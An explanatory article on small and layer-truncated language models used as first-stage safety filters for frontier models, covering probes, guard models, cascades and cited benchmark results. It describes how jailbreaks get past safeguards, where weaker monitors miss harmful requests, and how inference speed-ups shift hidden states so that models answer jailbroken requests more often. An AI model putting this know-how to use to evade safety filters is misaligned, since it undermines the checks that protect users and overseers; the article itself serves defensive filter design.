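# Small and layer-truncated language models as first-stage safety filters for frontier AI models

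## What a first-stage filter is and where it sits

A first-stage filter is a small, cheap classifier that screens the text going into a large AI model (the protected model), the text coming out, or both. It checks all the traffic, lets most of it through, and either blocks the rest or sends it to a slower, more accurate check. The protected model is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Developers mostly keep such models closed and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive the answer. Using a second frontier model as the filter would be slow and expensive, so the filter has to be much smaller. Some filters are small language models trained for the job, some are language models with their upper layers removed, and some are tiny classifiers that use numbers the protected model already computes.

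### One request, from user to answer

Suppose a parent asks a household-advice app which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The app adds its own instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation, then sends all of this through the API as a prompt. Before the protected model processes the prompt, a filter can score how likely the request is to be harmful. The request goes on to the model unless the score is high, in which case the service can refuse it, pass it to a second check, or send it to a less capable model, called a fallback. Stopping a request at this point saves the computation needed to generate an answer. But the filter has to predict from the question what the answer will contain, and this question would look the same whether it came from a worried parent or someone planning harm.

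The protected model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most services stream the answer, so the user starts reading before it is finished. An output filter therefore has to score the text as it grows and cut the stream if the score gets too high. If it sees only the answer, it can also miss harmful content that looks harmless without the question.

An exchange classifier closes that gap by judging the answer together with the prompt that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores each batch of answer tokens as it arrives, along with the conversation so far. Human testers attacked both this classifier and an older system with separate input and output classifiers. A vulnerability counted as serious if the attack drew substantially detailed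 answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate, for about 50% more computation. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries. Because these counts are so small, the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

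### Layers, hidden states and what reads them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens in the text, and then a small neural network reworks each token's vector on its own. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) starts from a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot that has 24 layers in the part that writes replies and uses token vectors 2,560 numbers long.

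A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. It runs all of its own layers on the text. An ordinary language model can do the same job without special training if prompted for a yes-or-no verdict. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes such prompted classifiers as simple to set up, with costs that rise as traffic grows. Custom-trained classifiers take longer to build but usually run faster and cheaper.

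A probe is much smaller than either. It is a classifier, often a linear one, trained on a model's hidden states. In the simplest version that Cunningham and colleagues give, the probability of harm at token $t$ is

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $h_t$ is the token's hidden state at a chosen layer, $w$ holds one learned weight for each number in it, and $b$ is a learned constant. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. On a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, the whole classifier has 2,561 parameters. It can be that small because the layers underneath have already done the work of interpreting the text.

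A cascade runs classifiers in order of how much compute they use, so that the later ones receive only part of the traffic. The idea comes from object detection in computer vision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to Viola and Jones, who showed in 2001 that a first layer using little compute could reject the vast majority of image regions and leave the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones. In AI screening, the classifier that uses less compute is the first-stage filter, and the more compute-intensive one behind it is the second stage.

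### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

To turn a classifier's score into a decision, someone must pick a threshold, the score above which the filter flags an item. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 requests in a day, of which 20 are harmful. With the threshold at 0.8, it flags 14 of the 20 harmful requests and 50 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful items it catches, is 70%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is about 0.5%. Even so, 50 of its 64 flags are wrong, because harmless requests are far more common.

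Lowering the threshold to 0.3 lets the filter catch 19 of the 20 harmful requests, a recall of 95%, but it also flags 998 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 10%. A service that refused all of those harmless requests would soon lose the users who made them. In a cascade, those users notice little, because a flag only sends the request to the second stage. This tolerance for false positives is the main reason a weak classifier can be useful as the first stage. The second stage reads 1,017 requests instead of 10,000, an escalation rate of about 10%. One of the systems Cunningham and colleagues tested ran at about that rate.

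### Who runs the filter

Both providers and their customers run these filters, but they have different access to the protected model. A provider holds the model's weights and runs it, so it can train a probe on the hidden states and stop an answer mid-sentence. A customer of a closed API receives text but no hidden states, so it has to run a separate model as the filter.

That model can be ordinary. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for API customers, suggests screening user input with a lightweight model such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and limiting its reply to a simple classification. Customers can also download an open-weight guard model (one whose parameters are public) or train their own. Gibson and Elmalaha's *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* reports that Airbnb fine-tuned a model of about 2 billion effective parameters to enforce a policy on pricing and payment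 transparency. It matched frontier models on that task in under 100 milliseconds, at roughly a hundredth of the price. Airbnb's classifier screens content for publication on its site rather than guarding a language model, but the engineering problem is much the same.

The customer also has the advantage of knowing what its service is for, so the household-advice app can turn away questions that a general provider must answer for chemists. The customer's text filter keeps working when the customer switches to another protected model, whereas the provider generally has to retrain a probe for each new model version, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

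Builders have several ways to make a filter cheap, and not all of them are open to a customer.

| Method | What the builder does | Can a customer of a closed API use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small model | Fine-tunes a small language model on labelled examples | Yes |
| Distilling | Trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's labels or scores | Yes, from whatever the larger model outputs |
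| Quantising | Stores the filter's weights in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16 | Yes, on a model it hosts |
| Pruning | Deletes weights or units that contribute little | Yes, on a model it hosts |
| Truncating | Keeps only the lower layers and trains a small classifier on the hidden state at the cut | Yes, but only on an open-weight model |
| Reusing computation | Trains a probe on hidden states the protected model produces while answering | No |

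These methods can be combined. For example, a builder can truncate a model and then quantise what is left. The last row differs from the rest because a probe on the protected model adds almost no computation to what that model already does, while even a very short truncated model has to run its remaining layers over every request.

### Why add a filter to a model that already refuses

Separate safety classifiers are older than today's frontier models. In 2020 Xu and colleagues already called them a classic approach. They used classifiers of 256 million and 622 million parameters to check both the user's messages and the chatbot's for offensive language, the main concern at the time. When a classifier flagged a message, the chatbot gave a stock reply or changed the subject. Meta released Llama Guard in 2023, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) introduced Llama Guard 3, released alongside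 the Llama 3 models to check inputs and outputs. Google's ShieldGemma, also from 2024, came in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. By 2025 the Frontier Model Forum was discussing such classifiers as a way to keep models from helping with weapons and cyberattacks.

Developers also train the protected model itself to refuse harmful requests. Xu and colleagues thought that in the long run safety should be built into the model, so that it understands when what it is saying is unsafe. They pointed out that a separate filter takes extra computation and that anyone who has a copy of the model can remove the filter. The second objection matters much less for a closed model, because the provider controls all access to it.

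The best argument for adding a filter is that it makes different mistakes from the model. If each misses one harmful request in ten, and the misses are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. Real misses overlap, because a well-disguised request tends to fool both, so the true gain is smaller, though it can still be large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model with only its own training, and 4.4% of the time once the company added its first generation of classifiers. Developers call this layering defence-in-depth. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), they want it because sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still bypass safeguards about half the time.

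Another reason to use a separate filter is that operators can fix it quickly. When a new kind of misuse appears, they can retrain a small classifier or adjust its threshold without changing the protected model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also describes external safeguards as a way to constrain a model without the expense of retraining it.

A provider can also log a filter's scores and search them later for patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) gives the example of criminals using a company's stolen credentials, which is hard to spot without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. Many companies do not want a provider to keep their conversations, so Anthropic built a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The system looks for misuse spread across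 many requests, and it entered public beta in November 2026, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026).

### The weaker reader

The main doubt about this arrangement is that a weaker model is judging text meant for a stronger one. If the protected model can interpret a request that the filter cannot, the filter may pass it even if it is harmful. The Frontier Model Forum warns that smaller monitors may be less accurate, and the forum post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that spotting misuse is a capability, so stronger models could catch subtler cases.

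In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models no prompt filter running significantly faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They concede that the model in their proof may behave in contrived ways. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model, but it does not establish how often filters fail on ordinary traffic. It also assumes that the filter lacks full access to the protected model's internals, which is true of a customer's filter.

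A provider can avoid part of the problem by using the strong model's own understanding. According to the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a paper proposing minimum security standards, activation monitors can be harder to bypass than text filters for this reason. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Because these figures are measured against another classifier, they don't account for misuse that both missed. The assessment also comes too late to block the response, and it is less independent than a separate filter, because a prompt that misleads the model about what it is being asked to do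 can also mislead its assessment.

Customers of a closed API cannot read the protected model's activations. They can make the small model's task easier by giving it one narrow policy to enforce, as Airbnb did, or by having it only flag requests for a second stage to review. Neither method helps with requests whose harm the small model cannot detect, because unflagged requests never reach the second stage.

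## Making a filter by removing a language model's upper layers

Customers of a closed API cannot read the protected model's hidden states, but they can run a small open-weight model and read its hidden states instead. If a classifier can judge requests well from the hidden states at an intermediate layer, it doesn't need the layers above, and the customer can delete them. The truncated model can no longer generate text, but with the classifier attached it can still score requests.

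### The procedure

1. Choose an open-weight model small enough to run on every request. Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, for example, has half a billion parameters, 24 layers and token vectors 896 numbers long.
2. Collect texts labelled harmful or harmless, and split them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Run each text through the model once and save a hidden state after every layer. Builders usually save the last token's, because a token's vector can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last one reflects the whole text. Some average over all the tokens instead.
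4. Fit a separate linear classifier to the training examples at each layer.
5. Compare these classifiers on the validation set and pick a layer.
6. Delete every layer above it, along with the output layer that predicts the next token.
7. Measure the finished filter once on the test set, then put it into service.

For the fitting step, let $x_{i,\ell}$ be the vector saved for example $i$ at layer $\ell$, and let $y_i$ be $+1$ if the example is harmful and $-1$ if it is harmless. Regularised logistic regression finds the weights $w_\ell$ and the constant $b_\ell$ that minimise

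$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\,(w_\ell^\top x_{i,\ell}+b_\ell)}\right)+\lambda\,\lVert w_\ell\rVert^2$$

The first term grows when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The second term is the regularisation, which grows with the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts. Regularisation matters because training examples are often scarce. With 897 parameters and 100 examples, a linear classifier can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Once deployed, the filter scores each new text with the same formula as any other probe.

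Keeping $k$ of $L$ layers saves a fraction $1-k/L$ of the computation in the layers. The model file shrinks by a smaller fraction, because the table that turns tokens into vectors has to stay. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, that table holds roughly 0.14 billion of the 0.49 billion parameters, so keeping 12 of the 24 layers halves the computation in the layers but leaves 64% of the parameters.

### Layer Enhanced Classification

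Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) gave an early description of this method in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, calling it Layer Enhanced Classification. They fitted classifiers at every layer of several small models, using 5 to 3,000 training examples. On content safety, a classifier on the twelfth layer of Qwen 2.5 0.5B reached an F1 of 0.95 with 897 trainable parameters. On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.82, and the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 0.65 and 0.71. The Qwen classifier needed 15 examples to outscore GPT-4o. On prompt injection, where a user tries to turn a chatbot away from its instructions, it needed 55 examples and eventually reached 0.98, compared with GPT-4o's 0.92.

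F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A filter's F1 score depends heavily on how common harmful items are. At a threshold of 0.8, the household-advice filter from the previous section had a recall of 70% and a precision of 22% (14 correct flags out of 64), which gives an F1 of 0.33. At the same threshold, its F1 would be 0.82 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Benchmarks tend to be balanced, so their F1 scores are a poor guide to precision on real traffic.

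The content-safety result has a more specific weakness. Sawtell and colleagues took all their unsafe examples from one dataset, SALAD-Data, and all their safe ones from another, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which records real conversations with chatbots. The two sets of examples differ in length, style and subject as well as in harmfulness, so a classifier that had only learned to tell a benchmark question from a chat message would do well on this test and badly in deployment. The classifiers at layers 5, 12 and 24 all reached 0.95, which is consistent with surface features being enough. The same results could also arise if the harm were obvious, which is plausible because the unsafe sample left out prompts that someone had reworded to get past filters.

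In a second experiment from the same paper, Sawtell and colleagues trained classifiers to sort the unsafe prompts into SALAD-Data's 65 harm categories. All of these prompts came from one dataset, so recognising the dataset could not help a classifier tell fraud from violence. The twelfth-layer classifier reached a weighted F1 of 0.72, with safe prompts making up half the weight. If it scored about 0.95 on the safe prompts, it averaged about 0.49 on the harm categories, where guessing would have scored close to zero. The hidden state halfway up a very small model therefore carries a good deal of information about the kind of harm a prompt involves.

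The comparison with GPT-4o is also uneven. The small classifier was trained on examples from the same datasets used for the test, while GPT-4o and Llama Guard had to apply a general idea of harm without being given any. This supports a narrower conclusion than "better than GPT-4o", but one useful to a customer: a small classifier trained on a few dozen labelled examples of the policy to be enforced can outperform a much larger model that was given none.

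Sawtell and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, so their best-layer scores may be the best of many tries on the test data. With about 1,700 test examples, chance moves a score near 0.95 by roughly 0.005 either way, so choosing the layer on the test data probably inflates the headline score by no more than 0.01. It does weaken the claim that one layer beats another by 0.01. They call their classifier penalised logistic regression, but the software routine they used, RidgeClassifier, fits the labels by least squares. Its scores are not probabilities, so anyone copying the method who needs probabilities has to convert them.

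Scores vary more when safe and unsafe examples come from the same collection. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) trained linear classifiers on single layers of small models, with 500 examples for each domain of PolyGuard, a benchmark built on written policies. On Llama 3.2 3B, F1 ranged from 0.79 for social-media messaging to 0.99 for finance. It fell to 0.74 on ToxiGen, a dataset of hate speech that mostly avoids explicit slurs. A linear classifier on one layer seems to detect content that breaks a clear rule much better than content whose harm is implied.

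### Cutting at layer 22 of 36

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tried the approach on harder material, the trajectories of AI agents. An agent works by calling tools, such as an email account or a payment system, and its trajectory is the full record of requests, tool calls and results. For example, an agent that a user has asked to review an invoice may go on to pay it. Every message in that trajectory looks ordinary, but the payment is harmful because the user didn't authorise it.

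Their method, TACIT, trains classifiers on the hidden states of an unmodified language model. It avoids the main flaw in the content-safety test above. Jiao and Anderson used 9,487 trajectories from six benchmarks, each with safe and unsafe examples, and weighted the training data so that both classes of every benchmark counted equally. Recognising the benchmark therefore could not help the classifier predict the label. They also used validation data to choose the layer and kept a fifth of the trajectories for a single final test.

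On Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the validation macro-F1 of a single-layer probe rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22, and fell to 79.0 at the last layer. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items, given here out of 100. On the final test, the layer-22 probe scored 80.7, and AgentDoG-4B, the best open guard model in the comparison, scored 62.3.

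Cutting the model after layer 22 removes 14 of its 36 layers, or about 39% of the forward pass (one run of the text through the model). Jiao and Anderson calculated this saving and did not time it, but timings from another task make it believable. In *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) removed 13 of the 18 layers (72%) of Google's Gemma, and inference time fell by 76 to 78%. Removing a third of the layers of BERT, an older language model, reduced inference time by 32%.

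Jiao and Anderson also built a multi-layer readout, which picks out the most informative numbers at each layer and combines them. It scored 86.2 using all 36 layers and 85.3 using only the lowest 22, which is 99% of the full score with 61% of the computation. The 22-layer version also beat the single-layer probe by 4.6 points. The two need nearly the same computation, because the model has to run the lower layers anyway to reach layer 22, so a builder who cuts a model at some layer has little reason to read only that layer.

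These scores fall sharply on unfamiliar material. When Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested on it, the probe averaged 62.6 and the multi-layer readout 65.7, against 61.1 for the guard model AgentDoG-4B. The readout's lead over the guard model shrank from 24 points to fewer than 5. On TraceSafe, one of the six benchmarks, the probe dropped from 77.5 to 41.7, which is worse than chance. Most of the advantage thus came from training on examples like those in the test, so a customer needs labelled examples from its own traffic and should expect the filter to perform worse when that traffic changes.

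### Why middle layers often do better than the last

Jiao and Anderson attribute their results to a rough division between layers, in which the middle layers represent what a text means and the later ones use that to predict the next word. Information that does not affect the next word can fade in the later layers, even if it would be useful to a safety classifier.

Jiao and Anderson tested this with pairs of trajectories that were identical except for the description of the tool the agent called. In one pair, the agent passes a user's password to a Twitter login tool. The safe version of the tool names its two inputs "username" and "password" and describes them. The unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" and describes neither, so nothing indicates which input should receive the password. The output scores of three guard models ranked the unsafe version higher no more often than chance. But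 a direction fitted to the same models' hidden states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose models. The signal peaked in intermediate layers and weakened towards the last one. As a control, they made the same kind of edit to a tool the agent never used, and ranking accuracy fell to 54%. The hidden states therefore reflected whether the edit affected the agent's action, not just whether a description had been edited.

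Fine-tuning can move the best layer for a probe, in a way that fits this explanation. When Jiao and Anderson trained all of Qwen3-4B to output the word "safe" or "unsafe", the best layer moved from 22 to 33. In Llama-3.1-8B it moved from 16 to 32, the last layer. When the next word is the verdict, the late layers have to represent it. Cutting the fine-tuned Qwen model at layer 33 would save only 3 of its 36 layers, about 8%. The best layer is not always late after fine-tuning, though. Sawtell and colleagues got their best results from the two Llama Guard models at layer 7 of 16 and layer 12 of 32, but the gain over the last layer was only 0.02.

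Even in TACIT, the middle layer beat the last by only 1.9 points. The better reason to stop in the middle is that the upper layers take a lot of compute to run and improve the filter little or not at all.

### Choosing where to cut

Comparing every layer is cheap, because one pass over the examples yields the hidden states for all of them. Ermellino and colleagues use linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each:

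$$w_\ell\ \propto\ S_\ell^{-1}\left(\mu_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{safe}}\right)$$

Each $\mu_\ell$ is the average hidden state of one group at layer $\ell$, and $S_\ell$ measures how much the examples vary within their groups. Ermellino and colleagues project 50 safe and 50 unsafe validation examples onto this direction and compute the AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one. They train the final classifier at the layer with the highest AUROC. When they checked this method against a search through all the layers, their choice was always within 0.015 of the best achievable AUROC.

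They were looking for accuracy, but a builder who wants speed can use the same measurements to find the lowest layer that performs about as well as the best one. With 100 validation examples and an AUROC near 0.95, the sampling error is about 0.02, so layers within 0.015 of each other are practically tied, and the lowest of them is the sensible choice for speed. In the content-safety test on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, stopping at layer 5 instead of layer 12 would cut the computation in the layers from 50% of the full model's to 21%, with no visible loss. That test was easy, however. If a validation set lacks disguised or borderline requests, almost any layer will look good enough, and the builder may remove too many layers.

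Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues used probes to choose how many layers to keep, then fine-tuned the shortened model to identify types of security flaw in C and C++ code. Fine-tuning takes more compute than fitting a linear classifier but lets the remaining layers adapt. The probes predicted two standard measures of code complexity rather than the flaws themselves, because software can compute those measures without human labels. The researchers removed the layers above the point where the predictions stopped improving, which were 13 of Gemma's 18 layers and 8 of BERT's 24. After fine-tuning, the shortened models lost at most 1.2 points of accuracy, and Gemma gained up to 2.7 points in some runs.

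Accuracy depended on which layers were removed. With two more layers removed, Gemma scored between 2.5 and 7 points lower than the full model, and deleting layers at random instead of from the top reduced its accuracy by about 20% or more. Finding flaws in code is a different task from screening requests, so the same cutting depths may not suit a safety filter. Quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits, made the files even smaller but often slowed the models down on the researchers' graphics cards, so it is worth timing a model that combines it with truncation.

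### What the upper layers can add

There is evidence on the other side. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, fitted a harm direction at every layer and recorded how strongly each prompt's last token pointed along it. For harmful prompts this number stayed near zero through roughly the first 8 of 32 layers and then climbed all the way to the top. For harmless prompts it stayed flat or wavered. Their classifier reads the shape of the whole curve, including how high it ends, how steadily it rises and at which layer it first passes a set level. It did better with all the layers than with any selection of them:

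| Layers the classifier reads | F1 on Llama-3.1-8B | F1 on Mistral-7B | F1 on OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Top third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Best eight layers | 85.9 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Stopping a third of the way up lowers the score by about six points, which is a clear reason to avoid very short models. The differences near the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. The best single layer beat all three blocks of ten or eleven layers, including the one that contains it, so some of these gaps must come from how the classifier summarises the layers rather than from what the layers contain. The comparison in TACIT is cleaner because Jiao and Anderson used the same kind of multi-layer readout with and without the top 14 layers. Removing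 those layers lowered the score by 0.9 points.

A provider whose filter reads the layers of the protected model may as well use all of them, since they run anyway. A customer running a separate model as the filter pays for each layer, and must decide whether one more point of performance is worth a third or more of the computation. A small loss is often tolerable in a first-stage filter with a stronger check behind it, provided the loss is not concentrated in one kind of harm.

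The best layer to cut at may well depend on the category of harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that the harm signal typically appeared around layer 7 for jailbreaks, but around layer 19 for social stereotypes, where it also rose less steadily. A model cut at layer 16 would lose the layers where the stereotype signal emerges, and an average dominated by jailbreaks and explicit requests would hardly show the loss. Builders should therefore compare layers separately for each category they intend to block.

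### Pruning a guard model that writes its verdict

A guard model such as Llama Guard gives its verdict as text, either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the number of a harm category. It needs a working output layer to do this, so its builders shrink it by structural pruning, which means removing whole layers or units and then retraining the rest. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta did this to fit a guard model on a phone.

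To decide which layers to drop, they measured how much each one changes the vectors passing through it, using the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\langle x_{\text{in}},x_{\text{out}}\rangle}{\lVert x_{\text{in}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right]$$

A value close to 1 means that the layer barely changes the vector's direction, which makes the layer a good candidate for removal. The paper says that low similarity marks a small change, but this appears to be a mistake. Candidates for removal can be anywhere in the model. The team removed 4 of the model's 16 layers and narrowed the small neural network inside each remaining layer from 8,192 units to 6,400. They also cut the output layer from about 128,000 possible tokens to the 20 that a verdict can contain.

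| Step | Size afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting model, with 16-bit weights | 2.8 GB |
| Remove 4 layers and narrow the rest | 2.1 GB |
| Store the layers' weights in 4 bits | 0.9 GB |
| Store the token table in 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
| Keep only 20 output tokens | 0.4 GB |

Pruning the layers accounts for 0.7 GB of the 2.4 GB saved, and the 4-bit formats for 1.6 GB. To recover accuracy, the team fine-tuned the model with the 4-bit rounding already in place, so that the weights could adapt to it. They also trained the model to match the outputs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and this distillation added 1.3 points of F1 over ordinary fine-tuning. On a Motorola Razr phone, the model produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and at least 30 tokens a second after that. A verdict is only a few tokens long, so nearly all the delay comes before the first token.

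In English, the compressed model slightly outscored the uncompressed 1-billion-parameter version on Meta's internal test, with an F1 of 0.904 against 0.899 and a false positive rate of 8.4% against 9.0%. Testing only in English would have missed a rise in the false positive rate in six of the eight other languages that Fedorov and colleagues tested, including from 1.2% to 7.2% in French and from 6% to 13.5% in German.

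IBM also made its guard model Granite Guardian 3.2 5B by thinning a larger model. Ermellino and colleagues ran it without further training, and it beat the larger Llama Guard 3-8B in all twelve of PolyGuard's policy areas, with F1 scores between 0.63 and 0.88. But it scored only 0.19 on ToxiGen's hate speech, compared with 0.54 for Llama Guard. They did not test the original, unthinned model, so their results don't separate the effect of thinning from that of IBM's training data.

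### Speed-ups that change the hidden states

Removing the layers above a probe leaves the hidden states below the cut unchanged, because each layer depends only on the layers before it. Most other ways of reducing the cost of running a model alter those states, and research on a different kind of truncation shows the effects this can have.

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer holds dozens of small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Operators can speed up such a model by using fewer experts per token, often with a one-line change in the serving software. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects refusals in nine models, using about two thirds of the usual number of experts per token. The test prompts were harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers.

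Using three experts instead of four in Qwen1.5-MoE raised the share of these requests that drew a harmful answer from 46.6% to 65.0%. The share also rose significantly in two other models, by 9.5 and 6.6 percentage points, while two models became safer. Across the models with accuracy results, scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.8 points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Testing Qwen1.5-MoE with plain harmful requests would not have revealed the problem either, because its share of harmful answers did not change without the jailbreak.

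Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues traced much of the change to the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which many probes also read. Using fewer experts moved this vector towards the harmless side of the direction that governs refusal. Moving it back along that direction removed 97% of the increase in harmful answers that arose at the first generated token on Qwen1.5-MoE, and 71% on OLMoE, another affected model. Moving it along random directions did not help.

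They did not test a filter, and a classifier fitted after the change could learn to allow for the shift. The danger is greatest when a builder fits and tests a probe on the full model and someone later turns on a speed-up in that model. The probe would then apply its old weights and threshold to vectors that have shifted towards harmless. Quantising a model or deleting its middle layers raises the same concern. After any such change, the builder should refit the classifier on the new hidden states and test it again, including on jailbreaks.

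SafeStart's remedy is to run all the experts on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer experts on later tokens. This brought the change in harmful answers on the three affected models to between −0.6 and +1.3 points and kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed at moderate batch sizes. A filter that only reads a prompt and returns a score doesn't generate those later tokens, where the speed gain arises, so it should run every expert.

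## Other cheap first stages and how to choose among them

The main alternatives to truncation for making a low-compute filter are very small complete models and, for a provider, classifiers that reuse the protected model's hidden states.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares three of these options, though on sentiment rather than safety. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a truncated Llama 3.2 3B reached 95.8% accuracy, two small encoders (explained below) reached 95.3% and 94.3%, and a probe on the complete Llama model reached 95.2%. On the harder task of naming the emotion in a text, the truncated model scored 82.2%, while the probe and the better encoder both scored 87.7%. The scores for truncation and the encoders came from another team's study, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. For a simple yes-or-no question,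 at least, the method made little difference to accuracy, so the choice depends on access, training data and cost.

### Small encoders, and whether a guard needs to reason

An encoder is a transformer in which each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it. It processes the whole input in one pass but cannot write text, so a small linear layer turns its output into a label. Generative guards such as Llama Guard instead write their verdict as text, and some newer ones write out their reasoning first, which takes much longer.

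Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested whether that reasoning improves the verdict. The training data were 127,465 conversations, each with safety labels and a written rationale. Na trained one version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write the rationale and then the verdict, and another to write only the verdict. Averaged over three training runs, F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter encoder that Na trained on the labels alone, scored 82.90. GuardReasoner, a published reasoning guard trained on the same data, scored 82.05 with 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion.

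The guard seems to reach its verdict too early for its written reasoning to matter. When Na had the guard write its rationale several more times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5% of inputs. A linear probe on the guard's hidden states gave a confidence of harm of 0.67 near the start of the rationale and about the same at the verdict.

The two designs differed much more in recall at a low false positive rate. With thresholds set so that each guard flagged 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard gives nearly every item a score close to 0 or 1, so its scores rank the doubtful cases poorly, and a cascade uses that ranking to decide which requests to escalate. However, LeanGuard is an encoder and the reasoning guard is a decoder, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap. Recall of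 44.8% would also be poor for a first stage, though a first stage can usually tolerate a false positive rate above 1%.

LeanGuard also tolerates small training sets and wrong labels. It scored 81.43 with a quarter of the training set, about 32,000 conversations, and 80.56 when Na corrupted 30% of the labels. Na estimates that it needs about a hundredth of the reasoning guard's computation. The real reduction is smaller, because the estimate counts each generated token as another full pass over the input, while serving software normally stores its work on earlier tokens. LeanGuard is still much faster, because the reasoning guard has to write its rationale one token at a time.

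Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) argue the opposite in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, that guards that reason perform clearly better than guards that only classify. Their model, CoLaGuard, reasons without writing out the steps. They first train it to write rationales, then replace the written steps one at a time with passes in which the model takes its own last hidden state as the next input. The finished guard makes six such passes before giving its verdict. It matched GuardReasoner's F1 while running 12.9 times faster, and beat Llama Guard 3 by 8.2 points.

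However, Llama Guard 3 had different training data, so that lead is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Sai and colleagues' comparison also includes WildGuard, which classifies without reasoning. It averaged 84.0 on five sets of prompts, against 84.2 for CoLaGuard and 84.4 for GuardReasoner at similar sizes. Weighting the test sets by size widens the gap to between two and three points. Na's experiment is better evidence about the effect of reasoning because only the reasoning differed.

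OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has no safety training of this kind, provides better evidence for reasoning. In the same comparison, it averaged 74.2 when it answered directly and 80.6 when it reasoned first. This may be because a model given only a written policy has to work out how to apply it, whereas a trained classifier has already learned what to flag from thousands of examples. If so, the value of reasoning depends on how many labeled examples the builder has.

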